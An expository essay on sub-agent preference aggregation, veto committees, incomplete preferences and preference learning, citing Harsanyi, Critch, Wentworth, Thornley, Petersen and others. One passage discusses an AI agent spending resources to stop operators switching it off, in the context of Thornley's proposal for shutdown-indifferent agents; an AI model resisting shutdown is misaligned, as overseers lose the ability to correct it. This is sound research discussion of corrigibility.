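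The same would happen to our divided agent if Y were worth 5 to each part, because Y would then be no better for either part than a coin toss between X and Z. But Y is worth 6 to A and 5 to B, so it is better than the toss for A and as good for B, which is why some weights select it. Weighted sums can therefore produce compromises. They fail to do so when a compromise gives the parts no more than they would expect from a suitable gamble between the extremes, as in Ngo's example.

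Some readers of Ngo's argument replied that Alice and Bob could toss a coin once, before they merge, and create an agent that serves the winner from then on. Each would expect half the cake, and the agent would maximise expected utility. Others replied that people whose utility is proportional to cake have no reason to want an even split. Suppose a fixed monthly budget buys two cakes if spent on one of them but only one if spent on the other, and each month Alice and Bob are equally likely to be the cheaper one to serve. If they split the budget evenly, Alice gets one cake in the months when she is cheaper and half a cake in the others, or 0.75 on average. A merged agent with equal weights spends the whole budget on whoever is cheaper, so Alice gets two cakes or none, or one on average. Bob gains just as much. If instead their enjoyment fell with each extra slice, a weighted sum would divide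 the cake without a coin toss.

Ngo accepts most of this as an account of ideal bargaining but doubts that the deals would last. The loser of the toss gains nothing by keeping the agreement and has a strong incentive to break it. Anyone who learns that their cake will be expensive from now on has the same incentive. Each side also has a reason to misreport its costs and tastes. Outsiders could exploit the arrangement too. For example, a friend of Alice's might offer the pair cheap pies on condition that Alice eats them.

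He also gives the example of marriage. A couple who make some decisions separately will sometimes work against each other, which wastes effort. They could avoid this by letting one spouse decide everything and take the other's interests into account, but the other spouse would have to trust that their interests would continue to count. Most people would rather keep some power and accept the waste. One proposed solution for AI systems is to build a successor together, with each side checking its code, and then hand over all their resources to it. Ngo replies that this works only if the successor's goals are written explicitly in its code, and a neural network's goals aren't.

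### Bargaining over procedures

Because of these problems, Ngo thinks parts should bargain over ways of making decisions rather than over a utility function for the whole. They then also don't have to anticipate every choice they will face. He looks for procedures that are incentive-compatible, meaning that each part does best by following them honestly. For example, when two people share a cake, one can cut it and the other can choose a piece. Parts could also each control a certain kind of decision, take turns at random, vote between two options, or let one part choose which other part decides.

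He calls such an agent a coalitional agent. In the version he sketches, the parts bet on a prediction market about what will happen, bid in an auction for the right to carry out a plan, and vote on which values to use in evaluating plans. One possible voting method picks a part at random, with probability equal to its share of the votes, and adopts that part's favourite option. Parts that dislike this risk have a reason to agree on a compromise beforehand and all vote for it.

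It is harder to say what the whole wants under such a procedure than under a weighted sum, which gives the whole a utility function even if the weights are arbitrary. Ngo concedes that a decision procedure may have no beliefs or goals of its own, since it only turns the parts' contributions into a decision. He suggests treating the market prices as the whole's beliefs and the result of the vote as its goals, but describes the theory as vague and tentative. He hasn't shown that bargaining parts would settle on anything like this procedure.

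The argument from trust applies to some agents more than others. A company's sales department can agree to a deal and then ignore it. The gripping module in Armstrong's robot can't do this, because it doesn't represent the deal or the fact that the other modules have goals. If a programmer fixes the weights between modules like these, none of them can renege. Ngo's objection to weighted sums is therefore strongest for parts that meet something like his own strict criterion for a sub-agent.

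### When the parts have different beliefs

Harsanyi also assumed that everyone agrees on the probabilities. This is reasonable for a fair coin but not for, say, whether a new product will sell. In 1995 the economist Philippe Mongin proved that the theorem fails when people's beliefs differ. According to *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (Pivato and Tchouante, 2022), he showed that a whole that maximises expected utility then can't always respect unanimity.

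An example from Critch shows how the conflict arises. A robot has to divide a cake between its owners, also called Alice and Bob. Half a cake is worth 20 to each of them and a whole cake 30. Alice is 90 per cent sure the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, while Bob is 90 per cent sure it will look green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer the second policy, so a robot that respects unanimity should follow it.

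But no robot with fixed weights would, because the colour doesn't change what the cake is worth to anyone, so the robot makes the same comparison whichever colour it sees. It gives the whole cake to whoever has more than two-thirds of the weight, and splits it if both have less. If one of them has exactly two-thirds, the robot is indifferent between two divisions and could let the colour decide, but Critch finds that at least one of Alice and Bob would still expect less than 27.

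Mongin and Pivato (2018) describe this as a conflict between evaluating a choice before the uncertainty is resolved and evaluating it afterwards. Beforehand, both owners favour the bet. Afterwards, one has the whole cake and the other has none, for a total of 30, while an even split would have given them 40. A group can respect unanimous preferences at both stages when its members all accept the same probabilities, but not when their beliefs differ.

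Some economists respond that the whole shouldn't respect this kind of unanimity. Alice and Bob want the same policy only because they disagree about the colour, and at least one of them must be badly wrong about the odds. Pivato and Tchouante call such agreement spurious. In 2004 Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler proposed that the whole should respect unanimity only when all the parts agree on the probabilities that matter to the choice, so the robot wouldn't be required to accept the bet. They proved that under this condition the whole's utility must be a weighted sum of the parts' utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem, and its beliefs must be a weighted average of the parts' beliefs.

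Pivato and Tchouante show that people can agree on which act is best and on every relevant probability, yet still choose badly. Ann and Bob start out with the same beliefs about three possible states: 49 per cent for r, 2 per cent for s and 49 per cent for t. Ann then learns privately that t is false, and Bob learns privately that r is false. Each now gives s a probability of about 4 per cent. They have to choose between an act that pays them both 100 unless s is true and one that pays them both 100 only if s is true. Both expect about 96 from the first act and 4 from the second. But together their information rules out everything except s, so the first act will pay nothing. Averaging their beliefs doesn't help, because the average also gives s only about 4 per cent. If an agent's parts observe different things, they would need to share what they know before anyone combined their preferences.

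Critch takes the opposite approach, keeping unanimity and letting the weights change. According to his theorem, a Pareto-optimal policy evaluates each party's utility using that party's own beliefs, and multiplies each party's weight by the probability that party had assigned to what the system has since observed. Suppose Alice and Bob start with weights of 0.5. When the robot sees red, Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Giving Alice the whole cake now scores 0.45 × 30 = 13.5, compared with 10 for an even split and 1.5 for giving it all to Bob. If the robot sees green, the weights are reversed and Bob gets the cake, so the policy carries out the bet they both wanted. If Alice and Bob had held the same beliefs, both weights would have changed by the same factor and their ratio would have stayed fixed, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

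To prove this, Critch imagines that a coin toss has decided whether Alice's beliefs are true and the robot should serve her, or Bob's beliefs are true and it should serve him. Maximising a weighted sum of their expected utilities is then the same problem as serving a single owner without knowing how the coin landed. Each observation is evidence about the coin, so the robot shifts its weights as an ordinary reasoner updates probabilities. Critch suggests that a person made up of several such outlooks might experience this shift as discovering the answer to a moral question.

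The drawback is that a part can lose influence because it forecasts poorly. Suppose the robot divides a series of cakes, and Alice and Bob never change their odds for each one. After three red cakes in a row, Alice's weight is 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 times Bob's, and the robot will almost ignore him from then on. Bob's mistake about a sensor has nothing to do with how much he should count. Similarly, the part of a person that cares about her friends could lose influence because another part was better at predicting the weather.

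One defence of the theorem is that Bob expected to gain from the arrangement when he accepted it, and refusing would have left both him and Alice worse off by their own estimates. This defence works best for parties that really made an agreement, with full knowledge of each other's views, and the parts of a person never did. Critch assumes that each party knows what the other believes and still disagrees. He admits that this is unrealistic if Bob has seen things that Alice hasn't, since she should first learn from him. Even for parties that did make an agreement, *Servant of Many Masters* (2017), a later version of the paper, adds the condition that they remain willing to uphold it once its implicit bets are settled. After three red cakes, Bob has as much reason to break the deal as the loser of Ngo's coin toss.

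None of this affects Kulveit and Hadshar's toy model, because its parts share one model of the world. Parts that make the same predictions have nothing to bet on, so their weights stay the same whatever happens. A company's departments clearly make separate forecasts, and sometimes fight over them. Nobody knows whether a person's drives, or a trained network's components, have separate beliefs or share the same ones.

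## Committees in which every part has a veto

An agent that combines its parts' preferences by a weighted sum or a bargain always has a way to settle their disagreements. Other agents have no such method and change course only when no part objects. Wentworth described agents like this in *Why Subagents?* (2019) and concluded that they can lack a utility function without losing anything. Four years later he retracted that conclusion, and other researchers have since disputed the retraction.

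His example is an agent that chooses pizza toppings. It prefers pepperoni or mushroom to plain cheese, and likes both together best of all. If it has one topping, it won't swap it for the other. Its preferences are incomplete, which differs from indifference because an indifferent agent would swap back and forth as long as the swaps were free. Even so, a dealer can't run a money pump on the agent, because it accepts only trades that add toppings.

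### Turning missing preferences into a committee

We could still assign numbers to the pizzas, such as 0 for cheese, 1 for pepperoni, 2 for mushroom and 3 for both. These fit every preference the agent has, but they would fit just as well if we exchanged the 1 and the 2. Wentworth objects that assigning such numbers treats the missing preference as a fact we haven't discovered yet. He instead describes the agent as a committee of two. One member cares only about getting pepperoni, and the other cares only about getting mushroom. The committee makes a swap only if neither member objects.

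A committee in which every member has a veto can reproduce any preferences over a finite list of options, as long as the preferences contain no cycles. To build one, we write down every complete ranking that agrees with the agent's preferences and give each ranking to one member. The members then all share the agent's preferences. If the agent has no preference between two options, some members rank one higher and some rank the other higher, so at least one member vetoes a swap in either direction.

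This method usually gives the committee more members than it needs. The order dimension of the preferences is the smallest number of members that works. It is 1 for a complete ranking and 2 for the pizza agent, and it can be infinite if there are infinitely many options. A similar result holds for gambles. *The shape of incomplete preferences* (Nau, 2006) removes completeness from a standard set of axioms for choice under uncertainty and shows that a set of expected-utility functions then represents the agent's preferences.

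Suppose parts A and B form a veto committee. Their rankings are opposite, so every swap among X, Y and Z makes one part worse off, and that part vetoes it. The agent therefore keeps whichever of the three it starts with. If it starts from the deadlock N, which is worth 0 to both parts, neither part objects to any of the three, so the agent accepts and keeps whichever it is offered first. To an observer, the agent looks attached to the status quo. The observer also can't infer the parts' rankings from these choices, because a committee with the rankings Y–X–Z and Z–X–Y would refuse the same swaps among X, Y and Z.

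Wentworth was mainly interested in larger systems such as financial markets. The AI researcher Nate Soares illustrates Wentworth's argument in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*. Alice and Bob trade peppers and mushrooms at a price of 3 peppers per mushroom, and an outsider offers them 25,000 peppers for 10,000 mushrooms. If Alice, who cares more about peppers, owns nearly everything, the market accepts. If Bob, who cares more about mushrooms, owns nearly everything, it refuses, although the market price is the same. The market's choices depend on how wealth is distributed, and the traders won't redistribute it without getting something in return. Wentworth hypothesized that people work similarly, with parts that can veto decisions about the things those parts care about. This could explain why people often refuse to trade one sacred value against another.

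### A contract between the members

Soares objected that sensible traders wouldn't use their vetoes so rigidly. Suppose an outsider offers Alice and Bob two trades. In one, Alice loses 1 pepper and Bob gains 2 mushrooms. In the other, Alice gains 3 peppers and Bob loses 2 mushrooms. Alice would veto the first trade and Bob would veto the second. But if they accept both, and Alice then gives Bob a pepper, each ends up with one more pepper than before. Soares expects capable agents to find arrangements like this because they want the gains they would otherwise miss.

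This argument changed Wentworth's mind. He and David Lorell explained the new view in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), using the example of the two of them as a committee that has to share a pizza.

| Pizza | Value to David | Value to John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

Sometimes someone offers John and David a random pizza in exchange for the one they have, and they accept only if both prefer it. They will swap mushroom for pepperoni, but John vetoes swapping mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes swapping anchovy for pepperoni.

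Wentworth and Lorell call preferences like these strongly incomplete, meaning that the system prefers one option to another (here pepperoni to mushroom) but has no preference between either of them and a third (here anchovy). No utility function can represent such preferences. If we gave equal numbers to pizzas the system has no preference between, pepperoni and mushroom would both get the same number as anchovy, but pepperoni's number has to be higher than mushroom's.

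John and David can do better by signing a contract before any offers arrive. John promises not to veto swaps from mushroom to anchovy, and David promises not to veto swaps from anchovy to pepperoni. Together they now rank the pizzas sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese.

This contract can be a bad deal for one of them. Suppose they share a pizza on 100 evenings and get one offer each evening. On 20 evenings they have mushroom and can swap it for anchovy, and on the other 80 they have anchovy and can swap it for pepperoni. If both give up their vetoes, David loses anchovy far more often than he gains it. In Wentworth and Lorell's solution, John gives up his veto, and a random draw at the signing decides whether David gives up his. In this example, the right probability of David giving up his veto is one quarter.

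| Arrangement | Expected mushroom | Expected anchovy | Expected pepperoni | David's total | John's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 20 | 80 | 0 | 260 | 120 |
| Both give them up | 0 | 20 | 80 | 220 | 260 |
| Randomised contract | 0 | 80 | 20 | 280 | 140 |

The randomised contract keeps the expected number of anchovy evenings at 80 and replaces 20 expected evenings of mushroom with 20 of pepperoni, which both men prefer. Such a contract is always available when preferences are strongly incomplete. The expected number of anchovy evenings rises with the probability that John gives up his veto and falls with the probability that David gives up his, so some pair of probabilities leaves it unchanged.

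The argument depends on judging the contract by its overall chances. On a given evening, it may replace mushroom with anchovy, and the pair don't rank those two. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson, 2025) discusses when better chances are enough to make a gamble preferable. Suppose a coin flip decides which of two closed boxes holds a mushroom pizza and which holds anchovy. If the mushroom pizza is in the left box, the cook replaces it with pepperoni. The left box is then equally likely to hold pepperoni or anchovy, and the right box is equally likely to hold anchovy or mushroom.

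The left box offers better chances, but however the coin fell, the two boxes hold pizzas that John and David don't rank against each other. Under one principle, they must prefer the left box for its better chances. Under a rival principle, they don't have to, because the right box certainly holds nothing they rank below the contents of the left. Francis and Gustafsson defend the first principle, which also supports the contract.

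### From a committee to a single utility function

Wentworth and Lorell show that a utility function fits the preferences of any system if they are not strongly incomplete. They group together options that the system doesn't rank against each other. The groups form a single order, because any exception would be a case of strong incompleteness, and each group gets a number according to its place. In our example, David has a three-quarters chance of still having his veto after the draw, and a utility function fits the pair's choices whether or not he does. If he keeps it, pepperoni and anchovy share a number between those of sausage and mushroom. If he loses it, pepperoni gets a higher number than anchovy.

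Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a committee of utility maximisers has an incentive to keep making contracts until it becomes a single utility maximiser. They describe their argument as an intuitive sketch rather than a rigorous proof. The argument shows only that a committee with strongly incomplete preferences could improve on its current behaviour, not that their contract is the best available.

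The conclusion matters in AI safety because the philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed deliberately giving AI agents incomplete preferences. An agent with no preference between shutting down sooner and shutting down later would have no reason to spend resources to stop its operators from switching it off. If Wentworth and Lorell are right, such an agent would tend to acquire the missing preferences.

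### Planning ahead instead of completing preferences

Thornley had already argued in *There are no coherence theorems* that the conclusions of money-pump arguments aren't theorems, because they rest on substantive assumptions that may be false. He replied to Wentworth and Lorell that their committee loses out because it uses its vetoes short-sightedly. Suppose John and David have mushroom and know that if they accept anchovy, someone will then offer them pepperoni. If they consider only the next swap, John vetoes anchovy and they keep mushroom, although both prefer pepperoni.

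Thornley proposes comparing whole sequences of trades instead. The agent rules out a sequence if another is at least as good according to every member and better according to at least one, then chooses arbitrarily among the rest. The two men rule out keeping mushroom because ending up with pepperoni is better for both. They therefore accept anchovy and then either keep it or trade it for pepperoni, which avoids the loss without ranking anchovy against pepperoni.

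Wentworth answered that real agents rarely know in advance which trades they will be offered. Thornley responded that agents can treat an uncertain future as a gamble. Suppose the pepperoni offer has only a 50 per cent chance of arriving. Accepting anchovy and then taking pepperoni if possible is worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.5 to David, compared with 1 for mushroom. It is worth 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2 to John, the same as mushroom, so they should go ahead. If the chance is below 50 per cent, John expects to lose from the plan, and keeping mushroom is no longer a mistake by the committee's own standards.

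Thornley presents a dilemma. An agent that looks ahead can avoid the loss by planning, while one that doesn't won't notice the loss, so the loss gives it no reason to change its preferences. Wentworth and Lorell had mentioned that evolution or a far-sighted designer might shape a short-sighted agent's preferences. Thornley accepts that a designer might do this, but a designer who wanted the agent's preferences to be incomplete could leave them that way.

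The philosopher Johan Gustafsson objects to a different feature of the rule, that it makes an agent's choices depend on what it turned down earlier. Suppose John and David have given up pepperoni for anchovy, and someone now offers them mushroom. Under Thornley's rule, they should refuse because mushroom is worse than the pepperoni they once had. Gustafsson thinks the pepperoni is gone and shouldn't affect their choice, so they have no reason to refuse, since they don't prefer anchovy to mushroom. Thornley replies that an agent can stick to a plan even if some philosophers consider that irrational, which is enough for someone designing an artificial agent. It is also enough for someone predicting a divided agent, since the rule protects any agent that follows it.

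### Petersen's theorems

Sami Petersen (2023) develops a similar rule formally in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. His agent may choose any plan that is acceptable by its current preferences, unless that plan was previously worse than another acceptable one. Petersen proves that an agent following this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when outcomes are uncertain. Incomplete preferences therefore don't force an agent into strategies that are worse by its own standards.

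The rule might still make the agent behave more and more as if its preferences were complete, as its past choices close off later ones. Petersen calls this trammelling. He argues informally that it doesn't happen to agents that can foresee the decisions they may face. In his example, a hungry and thirsty mule can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, which are equally far away in different directions. Once the mule starts walking, we can predict where it will end up. But it picked its direction arbitrarily, so walking towards the hay wouldn't show that it prefers hay.

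Petersen has theorems about decisions the agent didn't foresee, although they don't cover chance events. No trammelling occurs if a new decision involves only options the agent already knew about. Trammelling is possible but limited when new options appear. He assumes that the options fall into groups, and that the agent ranks every option against the others in its group but against none outside it. The agent's choice then remains arbitrary between at least as many options as there are groups.

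Wentworth replied that the agent still completes its preferences, but does so at the beginning. Once it has picked a plan, it behaves as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. Critch's result supports him, because a Pareto-optimal plan maximises some weighted sum of the members' utilities if the agent can randomise.

In the discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen argues that an observer who relied on a complete ranking inferred from past choices would make false predictions. Suppose John and David can choose between mushroom, pepperoni and anchovy pizza. They never choose mushroom, so an observer might conclude that they are indifferent between the other two. They are then offered pepperoni, anchovy and a larger anchovy pizza that both prefer to the ordinary one. The observer would expect them to choose the larger anchovy pizza every time, but they may well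 choose pepperoni, because they don't rank it against either anchovy pizza.

Wentworth and Petersen can both be right, because Wentworth describes how the agent behaves after it has chosen a plan, and Petersen describes which plans it could have chosen. An observer can use a utility function to predict what the agent will do within one plan, but not what it would do if it started again.

### Whether the parts can make a deal

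Petersen points out that his theorems are about a single agent with gaps in its preferences, which isn't the same as a group of sub-agents. He thinks collusion would be the main initial obstacle to building such an agent out of sub-agents. A single agent has no reason to fill a gap if it gains nothing by doing so, but sub-agents with their own aims may keep looking for deals with each other.

Some parts, like the gripping module in Armstrong's robot, can't make deals. In Soares's dialogue, Wentworth observes that the pancreas and the thalamus won't start trading energy, however much they could gain. Soares agrees that many existing systems miss gains like this, but expects that highly capable AI systems won't. Wentworth still bets that most people are better described as systems that avoid choices leading back to where they started than as agents with a utility function.

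Even parts that can make deals may fail to agree because their beliefs differ, as Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge. In the example with 100 evenings, suppose John still expects 20 evenings with mushroom and 80 with anchovy, but David expects 5 and 95. John expects to lose 1 on each of the 20 mushroom evenings if he gives up his veto, and to gain 2 on each of the 80 anchovy evenings if David gives up his. He therefore needs David to give up his veto with a probability of at least 20/160, or 12.5 per cent. David expects to gain 2 on each of 5 evenings and to lose 1 on each of 95 if he gives up his veto, so he will accept a probability of at most 10/95, or about 10.5 per cent, and no contract of this kind satisfies both.

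Wentworth and Lorell suggest that bets or insurance might make agreement possible. But Mongin's theorem implies that a committee whose members keep different beliefs can't become an expected-utility maximiser that always respects unanimity.

When the beliefs do match, the parts still have to agree on how to divide the gains. With 20 mushroom evenings and 80 anchovy evenings, both men at least break even if David gives up his veto with any probability between one eighth and one half. David gets the whole gain at one eighth, and John gets it all at one half. The contract that keeps anchovy constant uses one quarter. Soares suggests that a fair deal might give each party a result halfway between its best and worst acceptable deals, which here means a probability of five sixteenths. If the two can't agree on a probability, they keep their vetoes and incomplete preferences. Wentworth and Lorell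 call this a bargaining breakdown, and their argument doesn't rule it out.

### What the committee of A and B would become

A committee of parts A and B doesn't prefer any of X, Y and Z to another, so under Wentworth and Lorell's definition its preferences over these three aren't strongly incomplete. All three options go into one group and get the same number. Oddly, the definition therefore treats the committee as indifferent, although A and B rank the options in exactly opposite orders.

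This changes if we add a lottery, L, with an even chance of X or Z. Replacing L with Y is a Pareto improvement, so the committee prefers Y to L. But it has no preference between X and Y, or between X and L, because A prefers X to both and B prefers both to X. The committee's preferences are now strongly incomplete, and the parts can gain from a contract.

A and B could arrange this in two ways. In one, B stops vetoing swaps from L to X, and A stops vetoing swaps from X to Y. With the right probabilities, the chance of ending up with X stays the same and Y replaces L. This ranks Y above X and X above L. In the other, A stops vetoing swaps from L to Z, and B stops vetoing swaps from Z to Y, which ranks Y above Z and Z above L.

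If the parts signed both contracts and gave up all four vetoes, the committee would rank each of X and Z above an even chance of getting one or the other, which no expected-utility maximiser can do. Wentworth and Lorell's method guarantees numbers that put the options in order, but those numbers need not be a utility function whose expected value also ranks gambles.

If the parts do agree to become an expected-utility maximiser with fixed weights, the ranking depends on the weights. The values below use A's and B's original scales.

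| Weight of part A | X | Y | Z | L | Resulting ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 7 | 5.7 | 3 | 5 | X, Y, L, Z |
| 50% | 5 | 5.5 | 5 | 5 | Y first, the others equal |
| 30% | 3 | 5.3 | 7 | 5 | Z, Y, L, X |

All three rankings put Y above L, which is the only preference the committee had originally. The original preferences don't determine which ranking the parts will settle on, because that depends on how they bargain and what each can insist on if the talks fail. If the agent already has X, part A can veto every change and has little reason to accept a low weight. If it has Z, part B is in that position. As Soares concedes, nobody can work out the result from the parts' utility functions alone, because it also depends on what each part considers fair.

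Petersen's theorem limiting trammelling applies to these four options. Y and L form one group, and X and Z are each in a group of their own, so an agent following his rule could still choose arbitrarily among X, Y and Z after any number of unforeseen decisions. But the theorem no longer applies if we add another lottery with a 55 per cent chance of X and a 45 per cent chance of Z, worth 5.5 to A and 4.5 to B. Both lotteries are worse than Y, but A prefers the new one and B prefers L, so the options no longer fall into separate groups.

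Before A and B make a deal, an observer might be able to show that the committee's preferences have gaps. Beresteanu and Rigotti (2025), in *Identification of Incomplete Preferences*, show that choice data can sometimes rule out that everyone in a population has complete preferences, although the data only put bounds on what those preferences are. Forcing the committee to choose between X and Z wouldn't fill the gap. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that a fully rational agent may look irrational when it is forced to choose between options it can't compare. After a deal, an observer may find a valid utility function, but its weights will reflect the terms A and B agreed on, and the same two parts could have agreed on different terms.

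## What can be inferred from the choices of the whole

An observer can usually see only an agent's behaviour, not the terms of a deal between its parts. Inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, tries to infer an agent's aims from its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and a computer searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward over time. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with a record of what an agent did and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Since real agents don't always act optimally, most methods assume noisy rationality, meaning that the agent takes better actions more often than worse ones. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who formalised the problem in 2000, showed that it has no unique answer. If we require only that the behaviour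 be optimal, a reward of zero everywhere explains any behaviour, because no other behaviour would have earned more.

### Any reward function fits any behaviour

The ambiguity is much worse when the observer doesn't know how rational the agent is. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split an agent into a reward function and a planner. The planner turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that every reward function fits the behaviour if it is paired with a suitable planner. One such planner ignores its reward function and always produces the observed behaviour, so it can be paired with any reward function.

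Suppose a woman drinks tea every morning. She may want nothing and drink it mechanically. She may get a reward of 1 for whatever she in fact does and 0 for anything else, and always take the action with the highest reward. Or she may get −1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else, and always take the action with the lowest reward. A perfect maximiser of one reward function behaves exactly like a perfect minimiser of its negative, so her behaviour is consistent with either loving tea or hating it.

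Scientists often use Occam's razor, choosing the simplest of the theories that fit the data equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. The strange explanations of the tea drinker are short by this measure, because any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce her behaviour, and the strange ones add only a few lines of code to that. The mirror image of a sensible explanation adds little more than two minus signs, so simplicity can't separate it from the original.

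Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, as a conjecture, that a sensible explanation of a person is longer than the strange ones because it has to describe her biases in detail. For instance, people will pay more for goods after seeing an irrelevant high number, and this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The results also depend on the programming language, since someone could design one in which the sensible explanation is very short.

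Watching the agent for longer doesn't help, because the argument already assumes that the observer knows exactly what the agent would do in every situation. An assistant that acted on the wrong explanation could do great harm. Whatever it did, the loss would be at least half the worst possible loss if a certain reward function that it couldn't rule out were the true one.

People nevertheless infer each other's wishes all the time, and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone. These are beliefs about which aims are likely and what counts as roughly rational. The earlier tests for sub-agents rely on one such assumption. When we unplug the radio and a module looks for other music, we assume it is competently seeking music, although it could be incompetently seeking silence.

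### One agent or two

The argument also applies to divided agents if we replace the reward function with a list of reward functions, one for each part, and the planner with an aggregation rule. For any such list, some rule produces the observed behaviour.

Suppose an agent chooses from X, Y and Z many times. It chooses X about half the time and Z the rest, in no obvious order. It could be a single agent whose odd reward function favours X on some dates and Z on others. It could be a single agent with part A's values and a fault that half the time makes it choose the option it values least. Or parts A and B could be taking turns in control.

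The faulty agent would make the same choices as the two parts on every menu of X, Y and Z, because B's ranking is the reverse of A's and so A's worst option is always B's best. We could tell the faulty agent apart from the A and B in our table by offering gambles. During a fault, the faulty agent is indifferent between Y and a gamble with a 40 per cent chance of Z and a 60 per cent chance of X, whereas B is indifferent only when the chance of Z is 50 per cent. But a part that valued Y at 4 instead of 5 would match the faulty agent on gambles too.

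The recorded choices are not evidence against the faulty agent, though most people would find it far-fetched. An observer who prefers the two-part account is assuming that agents rarely do the opposite of what they want. Even with that assumption, an observer can explain any pattern of choices if there is no limit on how many selves it may add.

### What a single-utility model infers from A and B

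Most methods for learning preferences assume that choices come from one utility function plus noise. That assumption is false if, for example, a fair coin puts either A or B in full control before each choice.

| Menu | A takes | B takes | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, Y | X | Y | Half each |
| Y, Z | Y | Z | Half each |
| X, Z | X | Z | Half each |
| X, Y, Z | X | Z | X half, Z half, Y never |

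The standard model of noisy choice gives each option a utility u. The probability of choosing X over Y is e^u(X) divided by e^u(X) + e^u(Y). If the agent takes each option half the time, their utilities must be equal. All three pairs split evenly, so an observer who has seen only pairs will infer that the agent is indifferent between X, Y and Z. Observing more choices between pairs won't change this, because the model already fits them perfectly.

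The model then predicts that the agent will take each option a third of the time when all three are available. The agent actually takes X and Z half the time each and never takes Y. Yet on the scales in our original table, Y has the highest total value, 11 against 10 for each of the others. An assistant that relied on the model would have no reason to offer Y, and one that copied the agent would never offer it.

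An observer who also saw choices from all three options could tell that no single utility function fits both kinds of menu under this model of noise. The agent never takes Y from the full menu, which the model can explain only if Y has a very low utility. But then the agent should almost never choose Y over X or Z when offered just two options, and it chooses Y half the time.

### Preference learning as a Borda count

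The even result for X, Y and Z follows from a general theorem. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study hidden context, which is anything that affects a comparison but that the learning program doesn't see. Examples are the identity of the person answering, their mood and the standard they were applying. In our example, the hidden context is which part was in control.

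They prove that the standard method, given unlimited comparisons, ranks options by their Borda count, which is the average probability that an option wins when paired with another. The name comes from a voting rule in which each voter gives a candidate one point for every candidate ranked below it. If A and B vote this way, A gives 2 points to X and 1 to Y, and B gives 2 to Z and 1 to Y. Each option gets 2 points in total, the same tie the single-utility model produced.

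The Borda count depends only on how often an option wins, not on how much each part cares. Suppose A is in control 52 per cent of the time. X beats each of the other options 52 per cent of the time, Y wins 50 per cent of its comparisons on average, and Z wins 48 per cent. The learned utility function therefore has A's ranking, with X first. But if we weight each part's values by its share of control, Y comes first with about 5.5, followed by X with 5.2 and Z with 4.8. Under the Borda count, Y can tie for first place but never win outright, because its average stays at 50 per cent whatever A's share is, as every extra win over Z comes with an extra loss to X.

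Siththaranjan and colleagues give a practical example. A company trains a chatbot to advise students on college applications, and asks its users whether they want to hear about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States. Most users come from richer families and would rather hear about other things. Suppose these users make up 80 per cent of the total and each loses 1 unit of utility from reading about the grant, while each of the others gains 10. Mentioning the grant gains the average user 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units, but it loses 80 per cent of the comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

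Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover from comparisons alone how options rank by average utility. As we saw with the scale problem, doubling B's numbers changes which option has the highest total without changing any of B's choices.

The standard method recovers the right ranking if hidden context acts like ordinary noise, raising or lowering the utility of each option independently and by similar amounts. Conflict between parts instead changes the utilities together and by different amounts. When A takes control, the utility of X rises from its average of 5 to 10 and that of Z falls from 5 to 0, while that of Y changes by only half a point.

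To see whether hidden context affects real data, Siththaranjan and colleagues used a public set of comparisons between chatbot responses. Raters had chosen the more helpful response in half of the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half. Kulveit suggested that these two aims might belong to separate parts of an AI system. The researchers trained one utility function on each half and one on the whole set. They then tested how often each function scored a harmful response above a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into answering harmful requests.

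| Comparisons used for training | Prefers the harmful response | Agrees with raters about helpfulness | r² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% | 0.89 |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% | 0.77 |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% | 0.53 |

The last column comes from a method that gives each response a range of possible utilities instead of one number. The statistic r² is the share of the variation in utility that the responses account for, and the method attributes the rest to hidden context. When the two sets of comparisons were mixed, r² fell, although the comparisons were not labelled by set. In a second version of the method, scoring each response near the bottom of its range cut the preference for harmful responses from 32.1 to 13.4 per cent, with no loss of accuracy about helpfulness.

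The r² values are useful for comparing datasets but harder to interpret alone. The second version gave 0.53 for the harmlessness comparisons by themselves, the same value the first version gave for the mixture. A low value also doesn't show how many aims are involved. For A and B, pairwise comparisons couldn't even reveal a conflict, because an indifferent agent choosing at random would produce the same even splits.

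### Keeping only the rankings that no choice contradicts

A more cautious observer could rank two options only when the agent's choices are consistent. The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed such a rule in *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009). It places one option above another only if the agent never chooses the second when the first is available. *Partial Utilitarianism* (Danan 2022) lists their paper among works on multiple selves and related sources of incomplete preferences.

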